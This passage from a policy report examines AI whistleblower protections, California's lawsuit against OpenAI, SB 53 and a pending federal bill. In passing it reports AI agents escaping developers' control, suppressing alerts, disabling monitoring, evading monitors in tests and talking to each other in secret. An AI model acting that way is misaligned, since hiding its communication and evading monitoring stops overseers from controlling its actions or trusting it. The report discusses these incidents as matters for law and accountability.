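These measures reduce the risk of a leak but can't eliminate it, and a single leak can expose a secret for good, so it seems reasonable to keep the full details of an architecture from most evaluators. The case for hiding a failed safeguard is much weaker. Publishing the failure before the company fixes the safeguard could help an attacker, but this usually justifies only a delay in publication.

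### California's lawsuit

A state can demand documents that a company refuses to show an evaluator. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to produce information. He sued the company on 16 November.

California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state argues that this created a public nuisance and violated its law against unfair and fraudulent business practices.

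California's lawsuit against OpenAI is partly about the company's safety claims. The attorney general's office says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

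If a court accepts this argument, a developer could pay heavily for a misleading safety claim even if no law required it to act on a failed test. In the shipping model, this would raise *F*, the company's loss from exposure.

The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. Bonta's office says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about them. The complaint describes OpenAI's response to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

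OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and cited the technical report, the independent report and stronger safeguards. OpenAI also says it was open with the attorney general's office and responded to its requests, according to TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı* (2026).

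The independent report is only a partial defence because the lawsuit is largely about safeguards and monitoring, and the investigators' agreement with OpenAI kept them from assessing the safeguards. OpenAI still deserves credit for letting outsiders publish an embarrassing account of its agents.

Bonta also uses OpenAI's disclosures against it. He cites its October report that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less, or not to look for such problems. A court could weaken that incentive by treating promptly disclosed faults more leniently than hidden ones.

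Bonta repeated the allegations in his newsletter the week the suit was filed, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court had tested any of them by then. His office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. The state can issue subpoenas, but it may need an insider to tell it which documents to demand.

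## Which warnings the law and company policies protect

An OpenAI employee who answers the California attorney general's request for information has some legal protection, but the extent depends on what the employee reports. Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and a company may not have broken any law by releasing a product that failed an internal test.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a hypothetical company whose internal test shows that users can get a new model to plan and carry out cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars of damage. The company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to get around, releases the model and publicly misrepresents the test results. Prosecutors might find some broad criminal law to use after a disaster, but Bullock and Arnold call it highly uncertain whether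 the company has done anything illegal. They doubted that, under the law in mid-2025, an employee who confidentially reported the results to a government agency and was then fired would have any remedy.

Congress has usually protected whistleblowers one industry at a time. Wilson and colleagues list aviation, nuclear power, mining and food safety among the industries with their own laws. A tester who objects to skipped checks on an air taxi may therefore have a federal law to rely on, but no federal whistleblower law is written specifically for testers at chatbot companies. Forty-four states also limit dismissals that offend "public policy", but courts have generally required the employee to identify a specific statute that someone broke.

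New York is the main exception. Its general whistleblower law protects employees who report serious and specific dangers to public health or safety, even when nobody has broken a law. This protection doesn't depend on a law about AI.

### California's SB 53

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects all employees, but only for reports of illegal acts. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, made more conduct by AI companies illegal, so their employees have more they can report under that law. SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis from early 2026, a large developer must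 publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks.

Under these duties, a company breaks the law if its framework says that a model which fails a certain test won't ship, and it ships the model anyway. Any employee who reasonably believes this happened can report it to the authorities. But if the framework promises only to "strongly consider" a delay, as Anthropic's scaling policy does for most situations, an employee will struggle to show that executives didn't consider it. Companies therefore have a legal reason to promise less. SB 53 limits this a little by requiring them to publish a justification when they materially change a framework.

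SB 53 also protects some reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law. This protection applies only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks that the term could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors don't qualify, and the California Assembly's committee analysis lists their removal among the changes to the bill. This is a serious omission because developers often hire contractors for red-teaming, so a contractor may be the one who finds a fault.

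The danger must also result from a "catastrophic risk". The definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* requires a single incident that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also be giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A model that could injure 30 people in each of ten incidents wouldn't qualify. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a person doesn't count either, however large it is. Much of Bullock and Arnold's example therefore falls outside this part of the law, although the company's false statements might still be a violation.

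Developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A failed test usually doesn't count as one. The definition in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* includes a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but excludes deception in an evaluation designed to bring it out. GPT-6 Astra evaded its monitors mostly in tests where it was told to, so OpenAI probably didn't have to report it. The Hugging Face attack is more likely to qualify, because nobody had told those agents to talk to each other in secret, but the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

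SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include outside evaluators, so the law wouldn't protect what OpenAI's three dismissed researchers told METR or Greenblatt, though it might protect warnings they gave their own managers. It also doesn't explicitly protect disclosures to the press, even in an emergency, so a law like this would have done little to protect the Meta employee who gave Reuters the company's chatbot rules.

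The law helps employees in court if they stay within its rules. If a company dismisses an engineer who reported to the attorney general three weeks earlier, the engineer has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. This helps because companies often give another reason for a dismissal, and they hold most of the records that could settle the question. A judge can also grant a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees.

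The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in under 11 minutes. An employee's lawsuit is a more realistic deterrent because it can lead to damages and legal fees.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. They have to send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter, except those accused in a report. LawAI points out that employees may use the anonymous channel if they suspect a problem in good faith, but they are protected against retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe the report. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, and it may not protect an identified employee whose report was honest but poorly supported.

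Even a protected report may not change a release. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law, and that the state office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty for violating SB 53's other rules from $10 million to $1 million. In the shipping model, where releasing the failed product was worth $90 million after subtracting the expected cost of harm, neither penalty would have stopped the firm from releasing it.

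### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover more people and more kinds of danger than SB 53. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any violation of federal law connected with AI, or a security weakness that could let somebody steal advanced AI technology. Most importantly for failed tests, it would also protect reports that a company hasn't responded appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The employee would only have to reasonably believe what they reported.

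The bill would cover dangers from any kind of model, even if they threatened fewer than 50 people. In Bullock and Arnold's example, the employee could report the test result and the weak safeguards to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or someone inside the company with the authority to act. The bill wouldn't protect a disclosure to the media or a watchdog group.

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department hadn't issued a final decision after 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. That option matters because the department's investigations can take years. Wilson and colleagues report that the department spent nearly four years investigating a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower.

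The bill borrows its complaint procedure from the aviation law, which gives employees only 90 days to file. The bill also lets employees sue up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after they learn the important facts, but an employee who misses the 90-day deadline may never be able to use the longer ones. Congress could prevent this by writing the filing deadline into the bill.

An employee who wins a case under the bill would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. An engineer who earned $300,000 a year and spent two years out of work would receive $1.2 million in back pay, plus interest. The bill would also make any contract that waives these rights unenforceable, including one that sends disputes to private arbitration. If the bill had been law in 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements couldn't have stopped former staff from making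 the reports it protects.

The bill had not become law by 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Its main sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Sayidali and colleagues report that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections in June, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass.

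If the bill hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and somebody would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Half of the bill's original sponsors are Democrats, so the change of control needn't end its chances.

### When a safety failure misleads investors

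Until Congress acts, an employee can sometimes use laws written to protect investors. Under Rule 21F-17(a) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), companies may not stop people from reporting possible violations of securities law to the agency. A confidentiality agreement that requires employees to ask permission first can therefore break the rule, even if the company never enforces the agreement.

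OpenAI employees relied on this rule in their July 2024 complaint. They alleged that the company made staff get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up the rewards Congress intended for whistleblowers. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to about 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of roughly $5 million each.

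The complaint also presented the safety problem as a securities problem, arguing that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to keep its public promises about safety. Wilson and colleagues point out that a company that made no such promises could build an equally dangerous model without misleading anyone, so this argument would not apply to it.

According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, employees of listed companies may have more protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but only if they report securities violations or fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's stock market listing may therefore have helped its staff. If the company told shareholders that a model had passed a test it had failed, an employee who reported this would have a much better case than one who could say only that the model was dangerous.

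### Two failed tests and one engineer

Suppose an engineer in California works on the safety team of a large frontier developer and learns of two failures. The company's hiring model has an impact ratio of 0.64 for Black applicants, below the company's minimum of 0.8. Its new frontier model gives expert help with biological weapons more often than the company's maximum allows. Executives release both models. The table shows when each law would protect a report to a suitable authority. It includes New York and the EU to show what would change if the engineer worked there.

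| | Hiring model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| California's general law | If the engineer reasonably believes its use is illegal discrimination | If the release breaks a law, such as SB 53's duty to follow the framework |
| SB 53's protection for reports of danger | No | Yes, if the danger is specific and substantial and meets the catastrophic threshold |
| New York's general law | If its use is illegal | If the release is illegal or creates a substantial and specific danger |
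| EU Whistleblower Directive | If it breaches EU law that the directive covers | If the release breaches the AI Act |
| Federal securities rules | If the company may have misled investors | If the company may have misled investors |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | If its use breaks federal law | If it breaks federal law or the company hasn't responded appropriately to the danger |

The hiring model is easier to report as a violation than as a danger. An unfair rejection can badly hurt an applicant, but it doesn't usually threaten public health or safety. Discrimination is already illegal, though, and a ratio below 0.8 is a traditional warning sign of it. The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe there is discrimination, not proof. A ratio of 0.82 that missed a company limit of 0.9 would be much weaker support for a report.

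No general law forbids a company from releasing a frontier model that failed an internal test. For protection, the engineer therefore needs to report a broken promise in the framework, a false public statement, or evidence that the danger is catastrophic. An engineer on the hiring team who saw the same result might not be a covered employee, and could safely report a broken promise but perhaps not the danger itself.

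The EU's directive, like California's general law, protects only reports of lawbreaking. The AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the Act, and the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has its own channel for reports. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, so an employee may be able to report a missing evaluation as a breach without proving that the model is dangerous. According to LawAI, the directive also protects a whistleblower's relatives, which SB 53 doesn't. In the San Francisco area, where couples often both work in AI, one partner might stay silent to protect the other's job.

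### When skipping a test is illegal

Laws that require audits make violations easier for employees to report, because people rarely disagree about whether an audit took place. Under New York City's hiring law, for example, a recruiter can report a missing audit without knowing statistics.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to the July 2026 edition of *AI: The Washington Report*, a policy newsletter. SB 53 doesn't require outside audits. An annual audit can still miss a model that a company trains and releases before the next one, so employees' warnings remain useful even where the law requires audits.

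Federal law may replace these rules. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would have required audits of the largest developers twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In the model of a firm that avoids testing, skipping the test was no longer profitable once doing so cost the firm more than $27 million on average. A single $1 million fine is far below that threshold, but daily fines of that size would exceed it in four weeks if the regulator always detected the skipped test.

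The draft's authors have since split it into 11 bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers submit to review by independent organisations and report safety incidents, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Act would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, Illinois and New York (the RAISE Act) with federal rules, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the authors.

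Replacing state laws with a federal one could unintentionally weaken whistleblowers' position. If SB 53 no longer required companies to follow their published frameworks, employees could no longer report a breach of the framework as a violation of California law. The effect would depend largely on what the federal law required instead. By late November, Trahan was reportedly reworking the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one.

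### What company policies add

A company can protect reports that the law leaves out, without waiting for Congress. Its policy could cover contractors, dangers too small for SB 53 to cover, and conversations with outside evaluators. OpenAI publishes its policy, but outsiders can't check whether an unpublished one, such as xAI's, covers any of these.

Even a published policy can leave employees unsure whether they may report concerns outside the company. OpenAI had said it didn't "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement agencies. Wilson and colleagues pointed out in June 2025 that this isn't clearly a promise not to punish employees who make them, and that it didn't appear to cover disclosures to Congress. They quote an AI employee, whose employer they don't name, who knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. The employee may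 have been wrong about the law, but believing that a contract forbids reporting can keep someone silent even if it doesn't.

It also matters who investigates, but SB 53 requires only a "reasonable" internal process and doesn't specify who must run it. LawAI worries about processes run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive whom the report might accuse. An engineer who thinks the head of research ignored a failed test won't gain much from reporting it to that same person. Regular reports to the board help, provided they give directors enough detail to recognise the problem.

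Independent scorecards can compare what companies publish, but they can't show how well the published practices work. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 16 companies that had made eight promises to the US government on topics such as red-teaming, security and public reporting. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and counted an indicator as met only if the company's own public documents showed it. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

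A missing point could mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work and published no evidence. Only one of the eight promises required the companies to publish information. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their models from theft, but a company may have good reasons not to publish details of its security measures.

A company that meets 24 of the 30 indicators but documents only 15 of them would score 50%, while one that meets 18 and documents them all would score 60%, though the first has done more. Wang and colleagues knew about this limitation. They argue that using public documents makes the comparison fairer because companies control what they publish, and that companies that make public promises should show how they keep them.

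None of the 30 indicators covers whistleblowing. The closest is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. Companies can also earn a point for having a programme to detect insider threats, which may stop thieves but could also help managers identify a whistleblower. A company could earn another point for publishing safety evaluations, even if it published a failed test on the day it released the model.

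A better scorecard would give points for a policy that names who investigates, covers contractors and allows reports to regulators and evaluators. It would still need a survey to show whether staff trust the policy. The scores for the White House promises stop at the end of 2024, so they don't reflect OpenAI's revised policy or anything companies have done to comply with SB 53.

### Objections to stronger protection

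Companies worry that a whistleblower law would let disgruntled employees give away trade secrets. Supporters of the federal bill answer that it protects disclosures only to officials and to people inside the company. The Defend Trade Secrets Act already works in a similar way. It protects an employee who gives a secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but not one who gives it to a competitor or a newspaper. Wilson and colleagues say there are few examples of whistleblowers revealing trade secrets. The supporters' answer seems convincing for reports to a regulator, but it is less complete for reports to any member of Congress, whose office may be less used to protecting technical secrets.

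Unfounded reports are harder to deal with. Bullock and Arnold expect the federal bill wouldn't protect highly speculative fears about the future, and both the bill and SB 53 require a reasonable belief. That requirement excludes invented accusations but rightly protects honest mistakes, and false reports rose with protection in the Hamburg experiment. The drafters haven't really solved this problem, and a budget for expert investigators would help more than another definition.

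Bullock and Arnold also argue that protecting whistleblowers puts very little burden on honest companies, because they can comply by not retaliating. Protection doesn't delay a launch or require a particular test. This is mostly right, though a company may have to spend money defending a justified dismissal, and managers may hesitate to dismiss an underperforming employee who has recently filed a report.

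The remaining complaint is that nobody can know in advance what counts as a "substantial and specific" danger. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal employees have worked under this standard for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe before someone may speak. SB 53's numerical thresholds may be harder to apply, even though they look more precise. An engineer whose test shows that a model sometimes helps with a dangerous experiment can describe what the model did and why that worries experts, but it is nearly impossible to estimate whether the result could seriously injure 40 people or 60. Under SB 53, the engineer's protection may depend on the answer.
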